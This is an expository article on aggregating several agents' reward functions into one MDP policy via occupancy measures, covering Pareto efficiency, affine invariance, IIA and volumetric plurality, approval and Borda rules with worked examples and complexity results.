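# Social choice axioms for aggregated policies: Pareto efficiency, independence of irrelevant alternatives and voting over occupancy measures

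## Policies, occupancy measures and the axioms

Policy aggregation is the problem of choosing one policy, or way of acting, for several people who face the same sequential decision problem and disagree about what counts as a good result. It draws on social choice theory and the theory of Markov decision processes. Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. It goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits Kenneth Arrow with its modern method, which is to state the conditions a reasonable procedure should meet, called axioms, and prove which procedures meet them. Markov decision processes are the standard mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia combined the two theories in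 *Policy Aggregation* (2024) with the aim of aligning AI systems with whole groups of people instead of a single teacher, though the mathematics is the same whoever carries out the policy.

### One process, several reward functions

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state, and is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in every state. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state-action pair. The process never ends, so defining a policy's expected return $J(\pi)$ requires a convention for reducing the stream of rewards to one number. The discounted convention multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so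 that later rewards count for less, and scales the total by $1-\gamma$ so that the weights add up to 1. The average convention takes the long-run mean reward per step.

Suppose $n$ agents share the same states, actions and transition probabilities, but each agent $i$ has its own reward function $R_i$, and so its own return $J_i$ and favourite policy. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of an inspector who can visit at most one of five warehouses at each step. Each warehouse is in a normal, risky or incident state, and neglect makes it worse. The agents agree on all of this but disagree about which warehouses matter.

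There are too many policies to list and vote on. Five warehouses, each in one of three conditions, make 243 states. With six actions (visit one of the five, or none), there are $6^{243}$ deterministic policies, a number with 190 digits, not counting randomised ones. Voting therefore requires a more compact description of what a policy does.

### Counting visits

The occupancy measure of a policy is that description. It records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. In the discounted case, with time starting at zero,

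$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

and in the average case it is the long-run share of steps at which the process is in $s$ and the policy takes $a$. Either way it is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. For the warehouses the list has 1,458 entries, which a computer handles easily.

A guard has two posts, north and south, starts at the north post, and at each step either stays or crosses over. A guard who always crosses is at the north post at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the weights of those steps (1/2, 1/8, 1/32, ...) add up to 2/3, and the south post gets the remaining 1/3.

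Some lists of frequencies are out of reach. No guard who starts in the north can spend the whole time in the south. One balance equation for each state separates the possible lists from the impossible ones:

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, d(s',a'),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. On the left stands the total weight on a state. On the right stands the weight it receives from being a starting point, plus the weight that flows in from elsewhere. For the guard's north post this reads 2/3 = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3, as it should. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these the Bellman flow equations. The non-negative solutions are exactly the occupancy measures that some policy produces, a standard result that Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*, restate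 for the discounted case. Because every condition is linear, the solutions form a convex region with flat faces, the occupancy polytope.

In the average case, the starting term and the discount drop out. The weight on each state must equal the weight flowing into it, and the weights must sum to 1. This version also assumes, as Luo and Pappas (2026) state in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, that under every policy that keeps the same rule at all times, the process has only one set of states to which it keeps returning. If the guard's two posts were on separate islands, the equations would allow half the time on each, but a guard who starts on one island could never reach the other.

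What makes the polytope useful for voting is that return is linear on it:

$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,R_i(s,a).$$

A policy's value to an agent is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's frequency times the agent's reward for it. This is the dot product of the occupancy measure and the agent's reward vector. The reward vector points in the direction of improvement for that agent, and policies the agent finds equally good lie on the same flat slice perpendicular to it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the polytope of occupancy measures is the convex hull of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. So every agent has an optimal policy that is deterministic, and linear programming can find it.

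Getting back from an occupancy measure to a policy takes one division:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')}.$$

If the policy never visits $s$, the denominator is zero and the policy can be defined arbitrarily there. Müller and Montúfar note that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one when every policy visits every state with positive frequency. In the discounted case, this condition holds if each state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

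However, the correspondence between policies and occupancy measures does not preserve averages. Suppose the guard tosses a fair coin once, at the start, to decide between always crossing and never leaving the north post. The resulting occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' occupancy measures, with 1/2 on staying in the north, 1/3 on crossing from the north and 1/6 on crossing from the south. Dividing the frequency of staying in the north by the total frequency of being there gives a policy that stays with probability 0.6, whereas averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives 0.5. Returns are linear in the frequencies but generally not in the action probabilities, which is why the vote is over occupancy measures instead of action probabilities.

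Later arguments rely on the polytope's dimension. There is one coordinate for each state-action pair, and each state's balance equation removes one dimension. (In the average case, one balance equation follows from the rest, and the condition that everything sums to 1 takes its place.) If every state is always reached, each state adds its number of actions minus 1 to the dimension. Rules that rank a policy by the share of volume below it have to measure volume in that dimension, because the polytope has zero volume in the full coordinate space, just as a triangle has zero volume in three-dimensional space.

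With a single state, the balance equations reduce to the requirement that the action frequencies sum to 1. The polytope is then a simplex, which is a triangle for three actions and a tetrahedron for four. A policy is a lottery over actions, so the older theory of collective choice among lotteries becomes a special case of policy aggregation. This matters most for negative results, because a voting rule that violates an axiom on lotteries also violates it on policies.

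### Three actions and the trouble with sums

One example is a one-state problem with three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and three agents. Agents 1 and 2 have the same preferences and like $a$ best. Agent 3 likes $b$ best. Action $c$ is a compromise that agent 3 finds almost as good as $b$ and the other two find tolerable.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
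| Agent 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sum of rewards | 2 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Sum with agent 1's rewards doubled | 3 | 1 | 2.7 |

A policy that plays the actions with probabilities $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$ gives each of the first two agents $p_a + 0.6\,p_c$ and gives the third $p_b + 0.9\,p_c$.

The simplest way to aggregate is to add up the reward functions and find the best policy for the total. Here that is $c$, with a total of 2.1 against 2 for $a$. If agent 1's rewards are doubled, $a$ wins by 3 to 2.7. Any factor above 1.25 is enough to make $a$ win, and at exactly 1.25 every mixture of $a$ and $c$ has the same total. Shrinking agent 3's rewards by a little over a ninth also makes $a$ win. None of these rescalings changes how any agent ranks the policies.

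Constant shifts in reward do less damage. Adding 5 to all of one agent's rewards adds 5 to that agent's return under every policy, because the frequencies sum to 1, so the winner stays the same. This holds only if the process never stops, or at least if every policy runs for the same time. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences from their routes, points out that constant shifts are harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If a policy can prolong the episode, a bonus for every step favours policies that take longer.

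The sum's dependence on scale would not matter if we could measure the scales, but Alamdari and colleagues argue that we cannot, at least from an agent's behavior. An agent's best policy stays best when its rewards $R_i$ undergo a positive affine transformation to $\alpha R_i + \beta$, with $\alpha$ positive. Inverse reinforcement learning, which reconstructs rewards from behavior, therefore cannot distinguish the original rewards from the transformed ones.

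In practice the observer usually learns less than that. Agent 1, left alone, always takes action $a$, which shows that $a$ is its favourite but not whether it values $c$ at 0.6 or 0.1. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make the general point that no number of demonstrations can distinguish two reward functions that lead to the same expert behaviour. To recover the 0.6, one would have to offer agent 1 gambles and find that it is indifferent between $c$ for certain and a 60 per cent chance of $a$ with a 40 per cent chance of $b$. Even a complete set of such comparisons, covering the whole polytope, fixes an agent's return only up to a positive affine transformation, so its scale remains unknown.

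With more than one state, the rewards are more ambiguous than the returns. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any number chosen for each state. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$ can change the table of rewards considerably, but it shifts all returns by the same constant. This is because the added terms cancel over a whole discounted run, except for the one for the starting state, which is the same under every policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that such changes, combined with positive scaling, correspond exactly to the positive affine transformations of the return. The phrase "up to a positive affine transformation" therefore applies to returns, and to the rewards themselves only in simple cases.

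People's mistakes give some information about the scale of their rewards, because somebody who cares a great deal tends to err less often. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that, for an expert whose choices are noisy in a particular, well-behaved way, behaviour determines the reward function except for a state-dependent term like $\Phi$. This fixes the scale only in units of the noise. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* observes that larger rewards with correspondingly larger noise can fit the same choices, so a careful person with mild preferences may behave identically to a careless person with strong ones.

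Sums can still be reasonable in some cases. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, give the example of households whose solar output a grid operator must sometimes cut. If all the households have the same rooftop equipment and pay the same tariff, a lost unit plausibly means the same to each, so minimising the total loss is defensible. The paper recommends first deciding which comparisons between people the designer can justify. Where no common unit is available, the winner under a raw sum depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The 0-to-1 scale used for every agent in the three-action example is also a convention, and it is not evidence that the agents care equally.

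### Four axioms

Affine invariance requires that the collective choice stay the same when one agent's rewards are multiplied by a positive factor or shifted by a constant. Any rule that uses only the agents' rankings of policies satisfies this condition, because these changes don't affect the rankings. But such a rule cannot respond to real differences in how much people care.

A policy is Pareto efficient if no other available policy is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. A rule is Pareto efficient if it always chooses such a policy. Arrow's condition, the weak Pareto principle, applies only when every agent strictly prefers one alternative to another, so a rule can satisfy it and still choose an inefficient policy when some agent is indifferent between that policy and a better one.

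Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the group's ranking of two policies depend only on how the agents rank those two. It is one of the conditions that Arrow's impossibility theorem shows cannot all be satisfied together. Hall and colleagues use a more permissive version, in which the group's ranking of two outcomes may also depend on the numerical values the agents give those two. The raw sum satisfies this version but not Arrow's, because doubling agent 1's rewards reversed the sum's ranking of $a$ and $c$ without changing any agent's ranking of them. Below, IIA means Arrow's version unless stated otherwise.

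Anonymity, the simplest of the four, means that swapping the agents' names does not change the outcome. It suits agents of equal standing. Hall and colleagues leave it optional because some systems deliberately give certain users priority.

### The Pareto frontier of the example

Since agents 1 and 2 always get the same return, a two-dimensional plot can show every policy in the three-action example. In the triangle below, the horizontal axis is the return of agents 1 and 2, and the vertical axis is the return of agent 3.

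```
agent 3
1.0 |b  *  *  *  *
0.9 |    .          *  *  *  c
0.8 |        .                 *
0.7 |            .               *
0.6 |                .            *
0.5 |                    .          *
0.4 |                        .        *
0.3 |                            .      *
0.2 |                                .   *
0.1 |                                    . *
0.0 +----------------------------------------a
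     0                       0.6             1.0
                   agents 1 and 2 (each)
```

The starred edges, from $a$ to $c$ and from $c$ to $b$, are the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto efficient policies. Only the two ends of the dotted edge from $a$ to $b$ are on it. An even lottery between $a$ and $b$ gives everyone 0.5, whereas $c$ gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. Any policy that plays both $a$ and $b$ some of the time is also inefficient, because moving one percentage point of probability from each to $c$ gives agents 1 and 2 another 0.002 each and agent 3 another 0.008. Everyone would also prefer $c$ to playing all three actions equally often, the policy that might look most impartial, which yields about 0.53 for the first two agents and 0.63 for the third.

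The frontier typically has straight edges that meet at deterministic policies. Luo and Pappas prove for the average case that it is always a connected surface made of flat pieces, with deterministic policies at its corners. In the example, the two edges have very different slopes. From $a$ to $c$, agents 1 and 2 each lose 0.4 and agent 3 gains 0.9. From $c$ to $b$, agents 1 and 2 each lose another 0.6, while agent 3 gains only 0.1.

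## How voting rules work when alternatives are policies

The Pareto frontier excludes Pareto-dominated policies but still ranges from agent 3's worst policy, $a$, to its best, $b$. Voting rules can choose a point on it without comparing the sizes of different agents' rewards. Most of these rules require each policy's position in each agent's ranking, which is difficult to determine when there are so many policies.

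### From ranks to volumes

In an ordinary election, the Borda count has each voter give a candidate one point for every candidate they rank lower. In principle, we can apply the same method to an MDP by computing every deterministic policy's return for each agent, ranking the policies by return and adding up the points. But with $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states there are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, which is exponential in the number of states. In the inspector example, adding a sixth warehouse would increase the number of policies from a 190-digit number to a 617-digit one.

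Such a ballot would also count some policies twice. The guard with two posts has four deterministic policies, but two of them never leave the north post and differ only in what the guard would do at the south post. The ballot would list these two separately, although they have the same occupancy measure and so share one corner of the guard's triangular occupancy polytope.

The ballot also leaves out how good a compromise is. In the three-action example, agents 1 and 2 rank the actions $a, c, b$ and agent 3 ranks them $b, c, a$. The ordinary Borda count gives 4 points to $a$, 3 to $c$ and 2 to $b$. It would give the same points if $c$ were nearly worthless to everybody, as long as the rankings stayed the same.

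Alamdari and colleagues replace the number of policies ranked below a given policy with the share of the occupancy polytope's volume ranked below it. If $\mathcal{O}$ is the polytope and $\langle d, R_i\rangle$ is agent $i$'s return under the occupancy measure $d$, then

$$F_i(v) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{d \in \mathcal{O} : \langle d, R_i\rangle \le v\}}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{O})}$$

is the share of the volume that gives the agent a return of at most $v$. A policy's return quantile for agent $i$ is $F_i(J_i(\pi))$. It is also the probability that a policy drawn uniformly from the polytope is no better for the agent than $\pi$. A quantile depends only on the agent's ranking of policies, so we can rescale each agent's returns to run from 0 to 1. Agents who are indifferent between all policies drop out.

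In the three-action example the polytope is a triangle, and the policies that agent 1 finds equally good lie on parallel lines across it. Measuring the area on one side of each line gives

$$F_1(v) = \begin{cases} v^2/0.6 & \text{if } v \le 0.6,\\ 1-(1-v)^2/0.4 & \text{if } v \ge 0.6.\end{cases}$$

Agent 2 has the same function, and agent 3's has 0.9 in place of 0.6 and 0.1 in place of 0.4. Action $c$ therefore has a quantile of 0.6 for agents 1 and 2, and 0.9 for agent 3. These equal the agents' rewards for $c$, as they always do for the middle action on a triangle. Other returns can differ from their quantiles. For agent 1, a return of 0.8 has a quantile of 0.9.

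The quantiles contain information that the ranking of three actions lacks. Agent 3 likes $c$ at least as much as 90 per cent of all lotteries over the actions, whereas agent 1 likes it at least as much as only 60 per cent. Each figure depends solely on one agent's preferences between lotteries, so calculating it does not require comparing one agent's satisfaction with another's. However, a rule that adds the figures up treats equal shares of volume as equally important for everyone, which is a convention, as is the 0-to-1 scale.

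### Why uniform volume?

Measuring by volume weights each region of the polytope by its size. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) defend this equal weighting as the counterpart of neutrality, the requirement that a voting rule ignore the alternatives' names. They also warn that it can mislead. Suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, 99 voters like only 0, and one voter likes only 1. Single points have no length, so the natural extension of the Borda count ignores both and may choose a number that nobody likes.

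When the alternatives are policies, any increase in an agent's return also increases its quantile. This is because returns are linear, so policies close to an agent's favourite are almost as good as the favourite, and together they take up some volume.

"Uniform over policies" can mean uniform over action probabilities or uniform over occupancy measures, and we still have to choose between them. Suppose the guard's discount factor is 1/2, and we draw the two crossing probabilities, one for each post, uniformly and independently. Half of the resulting policies cross from the north less than half the time, but they fill only 40 per cent of the guard's occupancy polytope, because a guard who seldom goes south produces nearly the same occupancy measure whatever its policy at the south post. Occupancy measures are more convenient, but no axiom in the previous section requires them.

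Chooi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to alternatives that voters value more, for instance in proportion to the voters' total utility. This requires putting every voter's utilities on a common scale, which they do by making each voter's utilities add up to 1. The weights therefore reintroduce strength of preference.

### Why the density has a single peak

How hard the rules are to compute depends on the shape of $F_i$. Its slope at $v$ is the density $f_i(v)$, which is proportional to the size of the slice of the polytope where the agent's return is exactly $v$.

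Because the polytope is convex, it contains the midpoint between any point in one such slice and any point in another. That midpoint's return is halfway between the returns of the two slices, so the slice at the halfway return contains all these midpoints. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality (Gardner, 2002, *The Brunn-Minkowski inequality*), the set of midpoints is at least as large as the smaller of the two slices. The same holds for every other weighted average, so the slices cannot shrink and then grow again as the return rises, and the density has one peak.

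$F_i$ is convex (it gets steeper) below the peak and concave (it flattens out) above it, so the curve is S-shaped. For agents 1 and 2, the peak is at 0.6, where the line of equally good policies passes through $c$ and is longest. For agent 3, the peak is at 0.9.

### Plurality

Under plurality, each agent votes only for policies that give it its highest possible return, and the policy with the most votes wins. This definition does not use volumes. In the three-action example, $a$ wins with two votes, $b$ gets one, and $c$ gets none, although every agent ranks $c$ second among the actions and agent 3 values it almost as much as its favourite.

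When there is only one state, the winner can be found by counting how many agents have each action as a favourite, but finding it becomes very hard when there are many states. Alamdari and colleagues prove this by translating a known hard problem, maximum independent set, into a plurality vote. The problem is to find the largest set of points in a network with no two linked.

The translation makes one agent for each point and one state for each link. Each state has two actions, one for each endpoint of its link, and an agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the policy chooses its point. Every action leads to all states with equal probability, so no choice affects what happens next. An agent is fully satisfied only if the policy always chooses its point at every link that touches it. Two linked agents can't both be satisfied, because they want different actions in the state they share. The agents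 who vote for a policy therefore form an independent set, and any independent set has a policy that satisfies all its members. If three agents are all linked to one another, no policy can get more than one of their votes.

Maximum independent set is hard even to approximate, and so is finding the policy with the most plurality votes. For $n$ agents and any fixed $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction $1/n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ of the greatest possible number of votes, unless P = NP. With 10,000 agents, that fraction is about one hundredth, ignoring $\epsilon$. This is a worst-case result, and the networks used to prove it may look nothing like a real group of people.

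### Approval above a quantile

The $\alpha$-approval rule takes account of near-favourites, which plurality ignores. Agent $i$ approves every policy with $F_i(J_i(\pi)) \ge \alpha$, and the rule chooses a policy with the most approvals. Under 0.9-approval, an agent approves a policy if it is at least as good as 90 per cent of the volume. Alamdari and colleagues describe approved policies as those in the agent's "top $\alpha$ fraction", which for 0.9 would suggest the top 90 per cent, but their formula gives the top 10 per cent. A higher $\alpha$ is therefore stricter, whereas in ordinary $k$-approval, where each voter approves $k$ candidates, a higher $k$ is more lenient. Only the formula makes plurality the special case $\alpha = 1$.

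Under the $\alpha$-approval rule, every agent approves the same share of the volume, however easy or hard to please. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) instead give each voter a personal threshold of acceptable utility. They study which options a society should consent to, and also allow a polytope of options. If agents 1 and 2 found a return of 0.6 acceptable, and agent 3 one of 0.9, every agent would approve $c$. However, this approach requires asking agents for their thresholds, which can't be derived from their rankings of policies, whereas the $\alpha$-approval rule needs only the rankings.

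A fixed share of volume can correspond to very different returns. Agent 1 reaches the 0.9 quantile at 80 per cent of its maximum return. In a problem with one state and ten actions, where an agent values one action at 1 and the others at 0, the share of lotteries that give the agent more than $v$ is $(1-v)^9$. A return of about 0.23 therefore reaches the 0.9 quantile and is enough for approval. The threshold is this low because most lotteries spread their probability over many actions and put little on the one the agent values.

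#### Finding the winner

Low values of $\alpha$ are easy because every agent approves of the centroid, the polytope's centre of mass. By Grünbaum's inequality, any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex body leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume, about 37 per cent, on each side. Every agent therefore finds the centroid at least as good as that share of the policies. On a triangle the guaranteed share is 4/9, and playing the three actions equally often gives quantiles of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.45. For $\alpha$ up to $1/e$, a linear program can find the best policy among those that everyone approves, once the required returns are known.

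For $\alpha$ above 7/8, finding the winner is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. Alamdari and colleagues show this using MAX-2SAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy as many clauses as possible in a list of clauses such as "$x$ is true or $y$ is false".

Each variable becomes a state with two actions, "true" and "false". Each clause becomes three agents, one for each way to make the clause true. Up to a scale factor, an agent's return is the sum of the probabilities that the policy gives to the agent's two preferred actions, so it runs from 0 to 2. Plotting these two probabilities against each other maps the policies onto a unit square. The sum exceeds 3/2 in a corner triangle with an area of 1/8, so $F_i(3/2) = 7/8$.

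An agent who requires a quantile above 7/8 therefore needs a sum above 3/2. Neither probability can exceed 1, so both must exceed 1/2. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 then gives an assignment that satisfies the agent's clause. At most one of a clause's three agents can approve a given policy, because any two of them disagree about at least one variable. Conversely, an assignment that satisfies a clause gives one of its agents the full return of 2 and the others at most 1. The greatest number of approvals thus equals the greatest number of satisfied clauses.

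The theorems leave a gap between about 0.37 and 0.875. The 0.8-approval rule, which Alamdari and colleagues use in their experiments, falls in it.

In practice they find the winner with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each agent has a variable $z_i$ that is 1 if the agent approves and 0 if not:

$$\max \sum_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(d) \ge z_i\,F_i^{-1}(\alpha), \quad z_i \in \{0,1\}, \quad d \in \mathcal{O}.$$

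Here $F_i^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the return that agent $i$ requires to approve a policy. Setting $z_i = 1$ forces the policy to provide that return, while $z_i = 0$ requires only a return of at least 0, which every policy gives after rescaling. The states and actions enter only through the balance equations, which are linear, so the difficult part of the search grows with the number of agents. Ten agents have 1,024 possible sets of approvers, so even a solver that tried every set would need only 1,024 linear programs. Plurality uses the same program with a required return of 1 for every agent.

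#### The example

On the edge from $a$ to $c$, let $s$ be the weight on $c$. Agents 1 and 2 each have a return of $1-0.4s$ and a quantile of $1-0.4s^2$. Agent 3 has a return of $0.9s$ and a quantile of $0.9s^2$. Under 0.9-approval, agents 1 and 2 approve a policy when $s$ is at most 1/2, and agent 3 approves only when $s$ is 1. A policy on this edge therefore gets at most two approvals, from agents 1 and 2.

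The policies that tie for this maximum fill a tenth of the triangle. One of them plays $a$ 80 per cent of the time and $b$ otherwise, which misses a chance to do better for agent 3. Alamdari and colleagues break ties by the highest sum of returns. With returns normalised to between 0 and 1, that sum is $2 + 0.1s$ on the edge, so the winner has the largest permitted $s$ and plays $a$ and $c$ half the time each.

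For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.6, the same calculation gives a weight on $c$ of $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/0.4}$. The weight is 1 at $\alpha = 0.6$, about 0.71 at 0.8, 0.5 at 0.9 and 0 at 1. Below 0.6, $c$ still wins. A designer can therefore move the outcome anywhere between the policy with the highest normalised sum and the plurality winner by choosing $\alpha$, and the agents' preferences do not determine which value is right.

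### Borda

The volumetric Borda rule has no threshold to set. It chooses the policy with the highest sum of quantiles, $\sum_i F_i(J_i(\pi))$. On the edge from $a$ to $c$ the score is

$$2(1-0.4s^2) + 0.9s^2 = 2 + 0.1s^2,$$

which rises from 2 at $a$ to 2.1 at $c$. Between $c$ and $b$ it falls to 1. Moving away from the frontier only lowers the agents' returns, so $c$ wins. The ordinary Borda count over the three actions chose $a$.

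| Policy | Quantile, agents 1 and 2 | Quantile, agent 3 | Plurality votes | 0.9-approvals | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half $a$, half $c$ | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0 | 2 | 2.025 |
| $c$ | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 2.1 |
| $b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling agent 1's rewards, which moved the winner under the raw sum from $c$ to $a$, changes nothing in this table.

A similar score appears in the training of language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines the Borda score of a chatbot's response as its expected chance of winning a comparison with a randomly drawn response. According to the survey, the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of learning rewards from pairwise comparisons, ranks responses exactly by this score when there is enough data and the model is flexible enough. The distribution the responses are drawn from takes the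 place of volume, so changing it can change the ranking.

#### Is it hard to compute?

Alamdari and colleagues left this question open in 2024, and as of December 2026 no published result appears to settle it. They suspect the problem is NP-hard because it resembles maximising a sum of S-shaped functions over a convex set, which is NP-hard in general.

*DELMU* (2018), a paper on dividing up traffic in wireless networks, gives Udell and Boyd's argument for the general case. It starts from a hard problem in which every variable $r_i$ must be 0 or 1. The reduction lets the variables take any value in between but maximises $\sum_i r_i(r_i-1)$, which reaches its maximum of zero only if every variable is 0 or 1. Maximising this convex objective therefore pushes the variables to 0 or 1, and finding the right combination is hard.

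That argument does not carry over to Borda as it stands, because $r(r-1)$ falls before it rises, whereas a quantile never falls as the return increases. The $F_i$ also cannot take every S-shape, because they all come from slicing the same polytope. Still, Borda also favours corners in the example, since its score between $a$ and $c$ is lower than the straight line connecting its end values.

Borda is easier to approximate than plurality. Each agent contributes at most 1 to a policy's Borda score, so with $n$ agents the score is at most $n$. A policy that gives every agent a quantile of at least $q$ scores at least $qn$, which is at least a fraction $q$ of the best score. The centroid gives every agent a quantile of at least $1/e$, so it achieves at least $1/e$ (about 37 per cent) of the best Borda score. The max-quantile rule makes the lowest quantile as high as possible, so its guarantee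 is at least as good.

An upper bound can also be computed. *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (2014) notes that the convex envelope of an S-shaped function, the highest convex curve that stays below it, is particularly easy to calculate. Flipping this construction gives the lowest concave curve above each $F_i$. Maximising the sum of these concave curves is a convex problem, and its optimal value is at least the true maximum. In the three-action example, the bound is about 2.28 and the true maximum is 2.1.

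#### Two ways to compute a winner

For the general case, Alamdari and colleagues use another mixed-integer program. They choose a step size $\epsilon$ and measure $F_i$ at the returns $\epsilon$, $2\epsilon$ and so on up to 1. Each agent has a yes-or-no variable for each level, which can be "yes" only if the agent's return reaches that level. Each "yes" adds the increase in the quantile from the level below, so an agent's total is its quantile at the highest level reached. With ten agents and steps of 0.01, the program has 1,000 of these variables, compared with ten for approval.

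In effect, the program rounds every return down to the nearest level. Alamdari and colleagues point out that the policy it finds scores at least as high as the best rounded score, but may not be within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true maximum. In the three-action example, steps of 0.2 round agent 3's 0.9 down to 0.8. The program then gives $c$ a score of 1.91 and wrongly chooses $a$, which scores 2. With steps of 0.1, both 0.6 and 0.9 are on the grid, and the program correctly chooses $c$.

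The other method avoids whole-number variables. If the winning policy gives every agent a return at or above the peak of its density, only the concave parts of the curves matter. Maximising a sum of concave functions over a convex set is a convex problem, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. For their experiments, Alamdari and colleagues first used a linear program to check that some policy brings every agent to its peak. They then replaced the concave part of each curve with straight segments, which turned the problem into a linear program.

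That check shows that the concave region contains a policy, but not that it contains the winner. In the three-action example, the region contains only $c$, which wins. If agent 3 valued $c$ at 0.75 instead of 0.9, the peak of agent 3's density would move to 0.75. The region would still contain only $c$, so the method would return it, even though its Borda score would be 1.95 and $a$ would score 2. The policies labelled "Borda" in the experiments are therefore the best in the concave region, up to approximation, but may not be the best overall.

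### Estimating the quantiles

All these methods except plurality require computing volumes of a polytope, which has more than a thousand dimensions when there are 243 states and six actions. Alamdari and colleagues build their theory on a randomised algorithm by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan that approximates such volumes in polynomial time. To find the return that an agent needs for 0.9-approval, they guess a return, cut the polytope at that return, measure the volume below the cut, and raise or lower the guess. Each round halves the range of possible returns, so ten rounds locate the return to within a thousandth of the full range.

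Their experiments used a simpler procedure. They drew 500,000 random policies, computed every agent's return for each, and fitted a flexible S-shaped curve (a generalised logistic function) to the results. If the draws are uniform over the polytope, a sample of that size estimates any single quantile to within a fraction of a percentage point.

The curve is least certain at its upper end. For the agent who cares about one action in ten, only one random lottery in a billion gives a return above 0.9, so the sample would almost certainly contain none, and the curve there would be an extrapolation. This has little effect on 0.9-approval, because a tenth of the sample lies above the threshold, or on the Borda score, because the curve is almost flat there. Doubling this agent's return from 0.5 to 1 raises its quantile by only 0.002. Volumetric Borda can therefore greatly reduce the return of an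 agent who is already doing well to slightly raise another agent's quantile.

Every rule took less than ten minutes to run with 243 states, six actions and ten agents. The sampling took up to two hours on 20 parallel processes, but all the rules used the same sample. Alamdari and colleagues expect that scaling beyond thousands of agents, states and actions will require better algorithms.

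## Which rules guarantee Pareto efficiency

In an ordinary election, every standard voting rule is Pareto efficient, meaning that it ranks one candidate above another when all the voters do, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) note in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. When the alternatives are policies, volumetric Borda still guarantees an efficient winner. Plurality, $\alpha$-approval and max-quantile can leave many policies tied, some of them inefficient, and need a second step to choose among them.

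### Why the Borda winner is always efficient

Suppose policy $\pi'$ is at least as good as $\pi$ for everyone and better for agent 1. No agent's quantile is lower under $\pi'$, and agent 1's is higher, since a quantile always rises with the return. So $\pi'$ has a higher Borda score, and $\pi$ cannot win.

Luo and Pappas prove that, in the average case, a policy that optimises any strictly increasing function of the returns is Pareto efficient. They also show that such a policy is a mixture of efficient deterministic policies, with no more policies in the mixture than there are objectives. With ten agents, the Borda winner in the warehouse problem is therefore a mixture of at most ten of the $6^{243}$ deterministic policies.

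The proof requires $F_i$ to be strictly increasing, but not accurate. If a designer estimates the quantiles badly and fits a strictly increasing curve to them, the policy with the highest total may not be the true Borda winner, but it will still be efficient. Numerical precision is a bigger worry, because $F_i$ can be almost flat at high returns. A solver that stops within 0.002 of the best score could leave the agent who cares about one action in ten with half the return it could have had, without benefiting any other agent.

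### Breaking ties without waste

Plurality has a unique winner in the three-action example, but adding an action $d$ that is worth 1 to agents 1 and 2 and 0.3 to agent 3 creates a tie. Then $a$, $d$ and all their mixtures get two votes each, although $d$ is better than $a$ for agent 3 and equally good for the others. Plurality still satisfies the weak Pareto principle, because the winner gives some agent its maximum, so no other policy can be better for everyone.

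Approval can fail even that. Under 0.9-approval, playing $a$ 85 per cent of the time and $b$ otherwise gets two approvals, the maximum possible. It gives the agents 0.85, 0.85 and 0.15, whereas playing $a$ 70 per cent of the time and $c$ otherwise gives them 0.88, 0.88 and 0.27. With a lower threshold, the agents can lose more. Under 0.4-approval, all three agents approve both $c$ and the polytope's centroid, although the centroid gives each of them less (0.53, 0.53 and 0.63).

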